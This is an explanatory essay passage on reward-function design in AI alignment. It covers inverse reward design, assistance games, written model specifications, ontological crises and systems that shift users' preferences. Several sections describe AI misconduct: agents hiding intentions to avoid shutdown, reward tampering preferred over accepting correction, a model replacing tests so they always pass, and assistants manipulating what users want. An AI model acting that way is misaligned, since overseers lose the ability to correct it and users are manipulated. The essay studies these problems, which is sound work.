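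The second process doesn't solve it either, according to Byrnes, because it only selects among the reward functions the network can express. If all of them would make a powerful agent dangerous, improving the selection won't help.

Byrnes grants that trial and error works well today. Developers train an agent, see what it does, switch it off if they don't like the result, and change the reward. This stops working once an agent can foresee being switched off and plan to avoid it, for instance by hiding its intentions. Byrnes's later post, *Reward Function Design* (2025), adds that if a reward is based only on visible behaviour, a penalty for lying is indistinguishable from a penalty for getting caught. Byrnes thinks human brains partly avoid this because people can feel rewarded or ashamed just by thinking about what they are doing, but doesn't yet know how to design a reward function that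 works the same way.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a proof that supports part of this. In the environments it considers, an agent can be shut down or can tamper with its reward. Shutdown earns 0 from then on, while tampering replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the usual maximum. Suppose ordinary work earns at most 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is then worth at most 10. Tampering is worth more than 0.9 × 2/(1 − 0.9) = 18, even if the agent earns nothing on the step when it tampers. So an agent that can earn close to the maximum prefers tampering to work, and work to shutdown. The paper concludes that, across such environments, no single reward can meet all five criteria for accepting correction that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with safety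 first.

An agent might judge tampering by its present reward function, which gives no value to a larger number in the future. It would then have no reason to tamper, but it would still prefer working for a reward of 10 to accepting shutdown for a reward of 0.

Byrnes supports his claim that all the available rewards are dangerous with examples, most of which assume an agent that can drug, threaten or deceive people without anyone stopping it. The assistant that recommended early walks can do none of this, so correcting its reward from feedback is sensible. The dispute is about how long such correction remains possible, and Silver and Sutton give no reason to think it will last as agents become more capable. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver says the approach might help with safety, but he doesn't claim to have the answers and expects it to need an enormous amount of research.

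A reader replied to Byrnes that the same faults would hold back AI progress. If a system learns to write papers that only look good, its developers will have to solve that problem before they can build anything more powerful. Byrnes answered that developers could keep a reward button and press it only when they were sure of a result, such as money in the bank. This would produce capable and profitable systems that cared only about the button, and it would work until a system could seize it. I find this answer convincing for results that people can check afterwards, but much less so for research whose faults stay hidden for years, because nobody would know when to press the button.

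### Treating the function as evidence

A designer can also give a robot a reward function without having it take the function literally. Suppose the designer expects the robot to meet only dirt and grass, and the function gives any other terrain a weight of 0. The robot then meets a third kind of ground, and crossing it would save 1 unit of travel. Taken literally, the function gives crossing a value of 0 + 1 = 1 relative to going round, so the robot crosses. But if the robot treats the true weight as equally likely to be −10 (lava, say) or +2 (firm sand), the average weight is −4. Crossing is then worth −4 + 1 = −3, so the robot goes round.

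The robot needs a way of distinguishing the weight for grass, which is reliable, from the 0, which is not. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) provides one by treating the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, given the particular situations the designer had in mind. The method has four steps.

1. The robot works out how it would have behaved in the training environment under the designer's function, and under other functions the designer could have written.
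2. It assumes that the designer was more likely to write a function if the resulting behaviour in training was good by the true reward. The probability is proportional to e^(βV), where V is the true value of that behaviour and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards.
3. Using Bayes' rule, it turns these probabilities into probabilities for the true weights.
4. It plans a route that takes its remaining uncertainty into account.

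Suppose the training map offers a short cut over grass or a detour over dirt that reduces the reward by 1. The designer can either penalise grass, which makes the robot take the detour, or ignore it, which makes the robot take the short cut. Let β be 1 and the true weight of grass be either −2 or 0. If it is −2, the detour is worth −1 and the short cut −2, so the designer penalises grass with probability e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 73%. If it is 0, the short cut is better and the probability falls to 27%. A robot that initially gives both weights equal probability and then sees the penalty assigns a probability of 73% to the true weight being −2.

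The third terrain is not on the training map, so its weight could not have affected the robot's behaviour during training. The robot therefore learns nothing from the 0, and its beliefs about the terrain stay at 50–50.

The last step can be done in more than one way. A robot that maximises the average reward treats an uncertain weight as if it were known to equal its mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted more caution, so their robot planned for the worst of the weights it considered possible. The table gives the value of crossing under each rule, when going round is worth 0.

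| Possible true weights, equally likely | Literal reading | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 or +2 | 1, cross | −3, go round | −9, go round |
| −2 or +2 | 1, cross | 1, cross | −1, go round |
| −2 or +100 | 1, cross | 50, cross | −1, go round |

In the last row, the cautious robot gives up a very good bet. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava, and suggest that robots should ask the designer further questions. In the first row, a robot that asks would cross for 3 if the weight is +2 and go round for 0 if it is −10. That averages 1.5, so asking is worthwhile if it subtracts less than 1.5, though a robot that takes the function literally has no reason to ask.

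"Inverse Reward Design" tested the method in a simulated world with a training map of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps that were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. A robot that treated the designer's reward function as evidence entered lava much less often than one that took it literally. Both robots did worse when the designer's reward used a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could label lava as the target. The other robot's inference was harder because it reasoned from behaviour planned on squares the classifier had already labelled.

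The method can find a good reward only if the robot's set of possible rewards contains one. If the robot in the terrain example considered only weights of 0 and +2, it would value crossing at 1 + 1 = 2 and walk into the lava. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that the same kind of error can remove a system's reason to obey a shutdown command. A system that is unsure what people want obeys because the command is informative, but a system with the wrong set of possible rewards may conclude that it has nothing to learn. Carey therefore argues for systems whose obedience requires less to be correct, such as only one small module that developers have verified.

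### Learning the goal together

People other than designers can also supply evidence. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter θ that only the human knows. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human. Its aim is always to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

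In the example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. The robot initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely.

If the human makes what they like best, they make two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects this behaviour concludes only that θ is below 0.5, so it estimates θ at 0.25 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the human is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

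People who know that a robot is learning from them have a reason to teach it, so reading their choices as plain evidence of preference can be a mistake. For example, someone might choose to make one paperclip and one staple to teach the robot, even though the same choice would be slightly irrational if they were working alone.

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled them up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the human sees the blueprint. Both players gain a point whenever either one correctly places or removes a block, and both lose a point for each mistake. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the blueprint and the human's next actions, and plans with those predictions.

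Working with a simulated human, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a skilled human helper built about 3% and reduced the human's actions only to 241. Real participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. When someone removed one block from a wall that was too high, the first assistant often worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

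These results depend on a good model of how people behave. Simulated builders that only maximised reward had finished about 80% of the house after three minutes, when real people had finished 25%. Simulated builders that only imitated people were too slow, and a combination of imitation and planning came closest to human behaviour. The experiment also avoided the hardest part of the problem, because every participant had an exact blueprint, and no such blueprint exists for a goal like "treat me fairly".

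Laidlaw and colleagues sketch a version for chatbots in which one language model plays a user with a task described in words and another judges whether the assistant completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions and no reason to fool the user, because the judge is given the task description. But the reward would depend on how the judge interprets that description.

### Keeping the notion in words

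Developers already train models with written standards. *Claude's constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith, 2026) sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should behave and what values they should have. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to apply broad principles to new situations "rather than mechanically follow specific rules". OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, covers topics such as conflicting instructions, risky situations and honesty. OpenAI describes it as a mixture of background values and explicit rules, and uses it in training, evaluation and governance.

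A text can be used in training in several ways. Claude uses the constitution to critique and revise its own answers. Anthropic reports that Claude also uses it to write training data, including conversations where the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. In separate experiments, Anthropic has trained models on synthetic documents, some fictional stories and others about who Claude is.

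A rubric is narrower. Its criteria often carry points, a judge model marks each answer against them, and the total becomes the reward.

Training on revised answers or documents needs no reward function, so the developers haven't replaced the ordinary notion with a number there. In an earlier method for training character traits, by contrast, Claude ranked its own answers by how well they fitted a trait, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. That model is the same kind of scoring network as in RLHF, but it is trained on a model's reading of a text instead of raters' choices.

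A written standard therefore clarifies the explicandum, as Carnap wanted done before explication. It can also correct a common confusion about it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that raters mostly judge answers against a standard for assistants, and a specification states that standard openly. But when a judge model uses the text to score answers, the score is the explicatum, and it depends on the model, its instructions and the rule for adding up points as well as on the text.

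Suppose a rubric for a question about painkillers and blood pressure tablets gives 5 points for mentioning serious risks, 3 for being easy to follow and 4 for avoiding unnecessary warnings. Answer A explains the most likely problem in two sentences. Answer B explains the same problem and adds six rare but serious ones.

| How the judge reads "serious risks" | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Risks likely to affect this person | 5 + 3 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
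| All risks that could be grave | 0 + 3 + 4 = 7 | 5 + 0 + 4 = 9 |

Both readings fit the words, but they produce opposite rankings. The ranking also depends on the points. If being easy to follow earned 7 points, A would win on either reading, even though the criteria would be the same. A rubric written in plain English thus contains a scalar reward, with all the trade-offs that a scalar requires.

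Human readers, such as the annotators in Smart and colleagues' review, have similar trouble. Developers can look for unclear criteria by having two judges assess the same answers, but the raw agreement rate is a poor measure. If each judge passes 90% of answers, they will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. If they actually agree on 90%, their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44.

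Principles can also conflict even when everyone reads them the same way. A text that tells an assistant to respect people's choices and to care about their long-term interests doesn't settle whether to unblock the betting site on Friday. A rule to always follow the latest request would settle it, but it would defeat the purpose of a block that someone had deliberately set for a month. Rules make behaviour easier to predict, while broad principles work better in cases nobody foresaw, so a specification can reasonably contain both.

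Rubrics are also vulnerable to over-optimisation, as the experiment on medical questions showed, but a written rubric gives people a way to dispute the result. A pharmacist can point to the criterion on serious risks and explain why the judge misapplied it, whereas a network fitted only to raters' picks has no written criterion to point to. The developers can lose this advantage if they let the judge's verdict define what the rubric means. A similar danger arises when a model writes the training data for its successors, because a misreading could pass from one version to the next.

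### Proofs, advice and audits

For tasks with a reliable check, few methods work better than a fixed reward. It costs little to run, applies the same standard every time, and can reward a solution that experts would have dismissed. But the check has to cover what the user wants. A program can pass its tests because the model that wrote it has replaced them with ones that always pass. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest basing a coding assistant's reward on tests that the user cannot see, which gives the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hasn't noticed. Written criteria are still useful for qualities that tests miss, such as whether another programmer could understand the code.

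Open-ended advice has no such check. Someone who asks whether to leave their job may be pleased with the answer today, regret it in a month and be grateful in five years, and the designer of a grounded reward has to pick one of those dates. Treating the request as evidence makes more sense here, because the assistant then has a reason to find out whether the person is bored, underpaid or unwell. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF discourages such questions by rewarding single replies that raters like. But each question takes up the user's time, and an assistant with a poor model of people will ask the wrong ones or draw the wrong conclusions. A written standard can at least set limits that don't depend on the assistant guessing correctly, such as a requirement to mention the notice period and the loss of health insurance.

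Outside auditors need a measure that stays the same from year to year and that the developer doesn't control. A reward that adapts to each user is unsuitable because two users' scores would measure different things. A fixed scoring network gives repeatable results, but they become less informative if the developer also trains against it. A public written standard suits auditors better because outsiders can read and dispute it. OpenAI has released the Model Spec into the public domain with a set of evaluation prompts, and *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a newer set of tests of how well models follow it.

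Compliance scores from different years may not be comparable even if the specification stays the same, because the judge may change. Suppose last year's judge found that a model complied in 80% of its answers, and this year a newer judge finds that the model's successor complies in 86%. If the auditor kept last year's answers and the new judge passes 84% of them, then 4 of the 6 points come from the change of judge. An auditor who saved only the scores could not tell how much of the increase came from the new judge and how much from the new model.

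## Revising the function when the world, the concepts or the people change

An auditor who keeps last year's answers can tell whether the judge or the model has changed, but last year's standard may itself be out of date. Suppose that in 2005 someone built an assistant to help people stay in touch with their friends, and measured contact in minutes on the phone. A user who spent 120 minutes a week on calls in 2005 now spends 10, and exchanges 300 messages. By the old measure, this user has lost over 90% of their contact with friends. An assistant that maximised phone minutes might nag them to call people who hate phone calls, or hide their messages so that friends had to ring.

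The world has changed, so "minutes on the phone" no longer describes how friends keep in touch. A function can also fail because the word "contact" doesn't clearly include or exclude a new case, or because users come to want something different. These failures need different repairs. Adding messages to the measure is sensible in the first case, but if the assistant has led its users to want something new, updating the measure to match may only reward the assistant for having changed them.

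### New descriptions of the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied the most extreme version of this problem. An ontology is the set of things and features in terms of which a person or system describes the world. Designers write a utility function in those terms, so an agent that adopts a better description may find that its goal no longer has a clear meaning. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, someone has to translate the goal before the agent can pursue it.

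Designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about what happens in the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal.

The alternative is a map φ from new states to old ones. For each new state s, the map gives the probability that s corresponds to each old state, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

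U_new(s) = φ₁(s)U_old(1) + φ₂(s)U_old(2) + …

To find φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones. We can take a new state, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the prediction back. It should match the new model's direct prediction as closely as possible, and the same should hold in the other direction. The two models should also lead the agent to expect the same observations. A computer searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

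In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best maps matched each new end with the corresponding old end, and the new middle place with the old second and third places, with a probability of about a half each. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead valued the four places at 0, 1, 2 and 3, these maps would give the five places values of about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

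de Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it is impractical for large models. It also ignores why anyone valued the old states. A week of messages resembles a week of calls in that friends know each other's news, and resembles a week of silence in that the phone never rings. Comparing the two models can't show which resemblance matters.

Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, trace such problems to the fact that most concepts refer to bundles of features that usually occur together. People once defined death as the heart stopping, because someone whose heart stopped also became permanently unresponsive and their brain began to decay. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts. An AI police officer using the old definition would arrest the surgeons for causing deaths, even though their patients could recover. Franklin and colleagues use the term model splintering for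 cases where such features stop occurring together. Their remedy, concept extrapolation, is to extend the concept to the new situation while preserving as much of its meaning as possible, as doctors did when they generally redefined death as brain death.

In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong said that small changes of setting and complete changes of ontology lie on a continuum. He added that a concept can sometimes be extended in one clear way and sometimes in several. "Contact with friends" can be extended in several ways, depending on which part of its meaning the developer preserves.

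| What the developer preserves | Value of one message | Contact this week, in call minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Talking on the phone | 0 | 10 |
| Time spent on friends | 20 seconds | 10 + 100 = 110 |
| How close friends feel | 6 seconds | 10 + 30 = 40 |

The last row assumes that, when people both called and messaged, 100 messages went with the same increase in reported closeness as 10 minutes of calls. This evidence is rough, since people may send more messages to friends they already feel close to. While everyone phoned, all three measures gave 120 minutes, so the old data can't show which is right. Closeness is the best of the three to preserve, because it is probably why people wanted contact.

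A developer can train several functions that agree on the old cases but differ as much as possible on the new ones, and then ask someone to choose between them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that ACE, a proprietary algorithm that combines such diversification with unlabelled examples, solved the problem of the game-playing agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. The right choice in the coin game is obvious once somebody sees the alternatives, but there may be no obvious right choice between functions that differ about friendship.

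A measure of contact between friends, such as phone minutes, needs revising when it stops tracking the things it used to track. If calls fall by 90% and friends feel as close as ever, the measure has failed. If they also feel less close, the friendship may be fading, and changing the measure would hide that. A recovery in phone minutes doesn't necessarily mean the measure works again, because an assistant that nags its users into phoning makes the measure look good by changing their behaviour. Comparing them with similar people who don't have the assistant would reveal this.

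### When a concept is sure to translate

Some concepts survive a change of description better than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one observer's concept is guaranteed to be translatable into another's. They imagine two observers who make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden quantities. A quantity is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

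- Mediation: once an observer knows the quantity, learning about one part of the system reveals nothing more about the other parts.
- Redundancy: an observer can work out the quantity from any one part alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Widely separated regions have the same temperature, so a thermometer in any one of them can measure it. If we already know the temperature, knowing how molecules move in one region doesn't help to predict how they move in another.

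Suppose Alice explains a gas by its temperature, and Bob explains it by some other quantity that also meets the mediation condition. Bob's quantity must then contain everything that two regions of the gas have in common. That includes the temperature, which can be worked out from either region alone, so anyone who knows Bob's quantity can calculate the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use the complete details of one region as his hidden quantity, and if Alice's concept can't be worked out from that region alone, he can't recover it. The results hold approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

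*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls natural latents "a first answer" to the question of when concepts translate. They help less in a real ontological crisis, because a better theory usually makes different predictions from the old one, and the theorem covers only observations on which the two agree. Unlike temperature, "what people want" also seems to fail the redundancy condition. If someone asks on Monday to block a betting site and on Friday to unblock it, an observer would draw different conclusions from the two requests about what that person wants.

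### Cases that a concept never settled

Learning more facts doesn't always tell people how to extend a concept. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a creature that seems to be an ordinary cat but later grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. People who know everything about the creature may still not know whether to call it a cat, because nothing in their use of the word has prepared them for it. Waismann called this possibility open texture. It differs from vagueness, such as uncertainty about how many grains make a heap, because people can remove vagueness by choosing a number, whereas no definition of "cat" can cover everything that might happen.

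When astronomers found Eris, the existing use of "planet" also didn't settle whether it was one. Astronomers could measure Eris's mass and find out whether Pluto had cleared its orbit, but no measurement could show that clearing an orbit should matter. The members of the International Astronomical Union decided by a vote in 2006 that it should. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls their definition "simple and largely unproblematic", since it is much clearer than the old usage and still counts the other eight planets as planets. The definition still has open texture, because it covers only bodies that orbit the Sun and so doesn't settle what to call a similar body that orbits no star.

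Suppose the user's assistant now writes the messages to friends, and the user glances at each one and taps "send". Researchers could find out whether the friends feel closer as a result, and whether they would feel cheated if they knew. But people who agree on these facts may still disagree about whether the messages count as contact, because some think that keeping in touch means finding your own words. Disagreement that persists after people agree on the facts is the best sign that a case is open, since disagreement caused only by unknown facts tends to shrink as people learn them.

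Extending "what people want" to such cases is likewise part discovery and part decision. The user may already have a firm view about automated messages, which an assistant can discover by asking. If they have never thought about it, and both like the convenience and feel slightly ashamed, there may be no answer yet to discover. They then form a preference by deciding, and how the assistant phrases the question may affect what they decide. A reward model's scores don't show this difference, because it scores any message, whether or not people have settled how to judge such messages. If well-informed raters split evenly, a model fitted to their choices gives a middling score, which marks the message as moderately good when the question is still undecided.

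Who may decide what a concept covers depends on who is affected. Astronomers could reasonably settle their own technical vocabulary, and other people remain free to call Pluto a planet. The user can decide what counts as keeping in touch for their own purposes, though their friends have some claim to know whether the user or the assistant is writing to them. A public standard for assistants affects many more people and needs a process in which they have a say. Franklin and colleagues point out that a significant part of parliaments' legal work is clarifying concepts when new situations arise. The company that sells the assistant is poorly placed to decide alone, since counting automated messages as contact would let it advertise that its users see more of their friends.

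Whoever decides should reopen settled cases only for a good reason, and should record the new rule as a decision, with its date and reasons. Otherwise, people may later mistake the decision's effects for evidence that it was right. If an app labels automated messages "contact" for two years, its users may start to use the word that way, and a survey of usage will then seem to show that the company was right all along.

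### Sharing concepts before values

In a well-known experiment, young children watch someone pour the same amount of liquid into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and believe that the tall glass has more. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) uses this result to argue that people and AI systems must share concepts before they can share values. An adult and a child may both want to divide juice fairly but disagree about whether two glasses hold equal shares. Teaching the child about fairness wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume.

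Their examples from AI include a program that learned to apply the word "wolf" to snow in the background of photographs, and a self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian who was crossing away from a crosswalk. The car's concepts didn't cover pedestrians crossing there. A larger penalty for hitting pedestrians would not protect someone the car doesn't classify as a pedestrian.

Using the same words is weak evidence of sharing a concept. Rane and colleagues cite W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "stage in a rabbit's life", and the pointing doesn't show which. They suggest comparing how people and models represent things internally, connecting words to images and other experience, and letting people and systems correct misunderstandings in conversation, as people do with each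 other. They accept that similar internal representations don't guarantee that a model uses a concept as people do.

Language models have improved greatly since those failures, but a fluent model could still misapply a word in cases that nobody has checked. The proposal is therefore good advice about testing. Before asking whether an assistant puts enough weight on contact with friends, developers can give it descriptions of a hundred varied weeks and check which ones it counts as including contact.

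The claim that concepts must come first is less convincing. People often learn concepts such as cruelty and fairness by learning what to object to, so in these cases concepts and values develop together. Concept alignment also cannot settle a case that people have not settled themselves, because there is no human verdict to match. A system that fully shared the concept would recognise that the case was undecided and could ask people about it, as an agent uncertain about its reward has reason to do.

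### When the system changes the person

People's wishes also change, and a system can be one of the causes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. The reward in their model also depends on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ. The same person can therefore rate the same event differently at different times, and the designer has to choose which ratings count.

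Suppose someone reads novels in the evening, and an app can show them short videos instead. Their present self rates an evening of videos at −5. One such evening changes their taste, and their changed self rates an evening of videos at +8. If the app does nothing, both selves rate the evening at 0, and the person keeps or regains their original taste. The app can either show videos on each of the next three evenings or do nothing on all three. Doing nothing on all three scores 0 on every objective below.

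| Objective | Whose ratings count | Three evenings of videos | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self they are each evening | −5 + 8 + 8 = 11 | Videos |
| Final reward | The self they end up as | 8 + 8 + 8 = 24 | Videos |
| Initial reward | The self they start as | −5 − 5 − 5 = −15 | Nothing |
| Natural shifts | The self they would be without the app | −15 | Nothing |
| Constrained real-time | Each evening's self, with no change in how their tastes develop | Not allowed | Nothing |
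| Myopic | Each evening's self, ignoring later evenings | −5 on the first evening | Nothing |
| Privileged | The self the designer considers correct | −15 or 24 | Depends on the designer |
| Unambiguous desirability | Both selves, neither of whom may do worse than without the app | −15 and 24 | Nothing |

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already come close to some of these objectives. Training a recommender system on clicks over time resembles optimising real-time reward, since each click reflects the person's preferences at that moment. RLHF can resemble optimising final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that persuades them gets credit for it.

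Suppose the same numbers describe swimming lessons for someone who is afraid of water. The present self rates a lesson at −5, the changed self rates it at +8, and the fear returns if the lessons stop. Most people would favour the lessons, although the calculation is the same as in the earlier case, where doing nothing may seem right. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure alone may not determine which objective is right.

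The initial-reward objective looks worse when it starts from the changed self. A system with this objective then shows videos every evening, and would continue even if the person's old taste came back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Refitting the reward model every few months may not fix it, because a person whose taste has been kept in place will keep asking for videos. The objective also does not always preserve the initial self. In an example from Derek Parfit, someone's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as a poet would make them hate it. A system that maximises the initial reward encourages them to become a poet and then keeps them at it, however miserable they are.

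Changing how far ahead the system plans helps with some kinds of influence and worsens others. Under real-time reward, the app does nothing if it plans for one evening, because showing videos would score −5, but it shows them if it plans for two, because the total is then −5 + 8 = 3. Clickbait, however, gets clicks at once and loses users' trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

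The real-time total also assumes that the two selves rate things in the same unit. If the changed self's +8 were +2 on the present self's scale, three evenings of videos would score −5 + 2 + 2 = −1, and the app would do nothing. Choices can't establish a common unit between two selves, just as they can't between two people. Unambiguous desirability doesn't need a common unit, because it compares each self's total only with that self's total for doing nothing. But doing nothing always passes its test, and *Constructive Alignment* objects that the system would often advise doing nothing in practice.

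### Limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* accepts that systems will influence what people want, and proposes limits on how they do it. The system pursues its estimate of what is good for the person, under three constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the person's short-term wants and deeper commitments, the person must endorse the result afterwards, and mistaken beliefs behind their preferences must not get worse. When the system is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

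A further constraint limits the size of the influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance at time t between the person's expected preferences with the system and under some baseline. Then

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ limits the shift at any one time and B is a budget for the whole period. If we measure taste from 0 (only novels) to 1 (only videos), a shift of 0.1 that lasts for 30 days uses up a budget of 3. The budget therefore catches a small, lasting change that a limit on each day would miss. It would also catch the lasting effect of a good course of swimming lessons.

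The choice of baseline largely determines which of these the system may do. *Constructive Alignment* suggests comparing a teaching system with a human tutor rather than with no teaching. If the baseline is a swimming teacher, the lessons need not use any of the budget. The paper also acknowledges that non-intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction.

Later endorsement is a weak safeguard without the other constraints. The person who now loves videos will endorse having been shown them, just as the final-reward objective gave the videos the highest score. Endorsement is a stronger safeguard if the person knows how the system changed them and still approves after some time without the system.

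### A change of mind, noise or the system's own effect

People's answers also vary when no system is trying to change them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a single available kidney. The patients differed in features such as expected years of life gained, number of dependent children and time on the waiting list. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six scenarios appeared twice in every session. Among the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, answers to a repeated scenario differed from the person's usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time. Answers varied more when the choice was harder.

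Some of this may be real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that the models agreed slightly less as the gap between sessions grew. Many people came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and a developer would want to capture only the first kind of change. The choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Models fitted to individuals also made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the least stable people than for the most stable.

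These were hypothetical choices by members of the public, and most of the 1,410 people who started didn't complete enough valid sessions to count. Still, the results suggest that if users change 10% of their answers after a fortnight with an assistant, this alone is no evidence that it has influenced them or that the reward function needs revising. Repeating questions within a session helps distinguish inconsistency from a change of mind. Someone who changes 12% of their answers within an hour and 14% over two weeks is mostly inconsistent, whereas someone who changes 3% and then 25% has probably changed their mind.

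Users' choices alone can't show whether the assistant changed their preferences, so developers need to compare users with people who didn't use it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that choosing the same thing repeatedly may reflect earlier exposure as well as an existing preference, and that a user's next request may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. *Constructive Alignment* cites an experiment before the 2018 American elections in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being than those who stayed on it.

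A company could run a similar trial before refitting its reward model. It could give the assistant to a random half of 1,000 volunteers and have everyone compare the same pairs of answers before and after three months. If 12% of choices change in both groups, there is little sign that the assistant had an effect. But if 12% change without the assistant and 30% with it, mostly in favour of more flattering answers, then refitting the function to users' new choices would reward the assistant for satisfying a taste it had created. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the gradual conversion of a system's own aims into its users' preferences "preference laundering".

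A difference between the groups doesn't prove that the influence was bad. Users might have learned from the assistant to prefer answers with a margin of error, and might be able to explain why this helps them. The company should be more suspicious if the change makes the assistant's reward easier to earn, if users can't give a reason for it, or if it fades when they take a break. Keeping the original reward function and ratings alongside the new ones would let outsiders see how much they have changed.

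Refusing to revise the function also affects people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants aligned with users' past preferences could anchor people to them and slow the development of a society's values. For example, if an assistant learned someone's diet before they became a vegetarian and keeps suggesting steak, it is influencing what they want.
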